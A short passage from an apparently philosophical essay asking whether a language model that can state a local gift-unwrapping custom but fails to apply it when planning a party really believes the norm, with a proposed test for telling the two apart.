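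If the failures were widespread enough, they would also count against the model's knowledge of the custom. A model might state the custom correctly whenever asked, but also schedule time for unwrapping, tell the guests to look forward to it, and write a story in which a polite local host tears the paper off at the door. If reminders made no difference, it would be natural to say that the model had learned little more than a sentence about the custom, especially if beliefs are dispositions to act. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a model use a state in producing its output supports the same conclusion, although the model would still be using a state that reliably guides its answers to direct questions.

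The models in these studies often apply the norms they can state, and they do better when the prompt is simple or tells them what to consider. Good performance wouldn't show that they accept the norms in Hart's sense, since a model can follow a custom just because the user wants it to.

The party planner would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could ask the model about the custom in one conversation and have it plan the party in another. If the plan included time for unwrapping, she could ask the model to check it against local customs, without saying which ones. If the model then removed the half hour, the most likely explanation would be that it had known about the custom but hadn't applied it until prompted.
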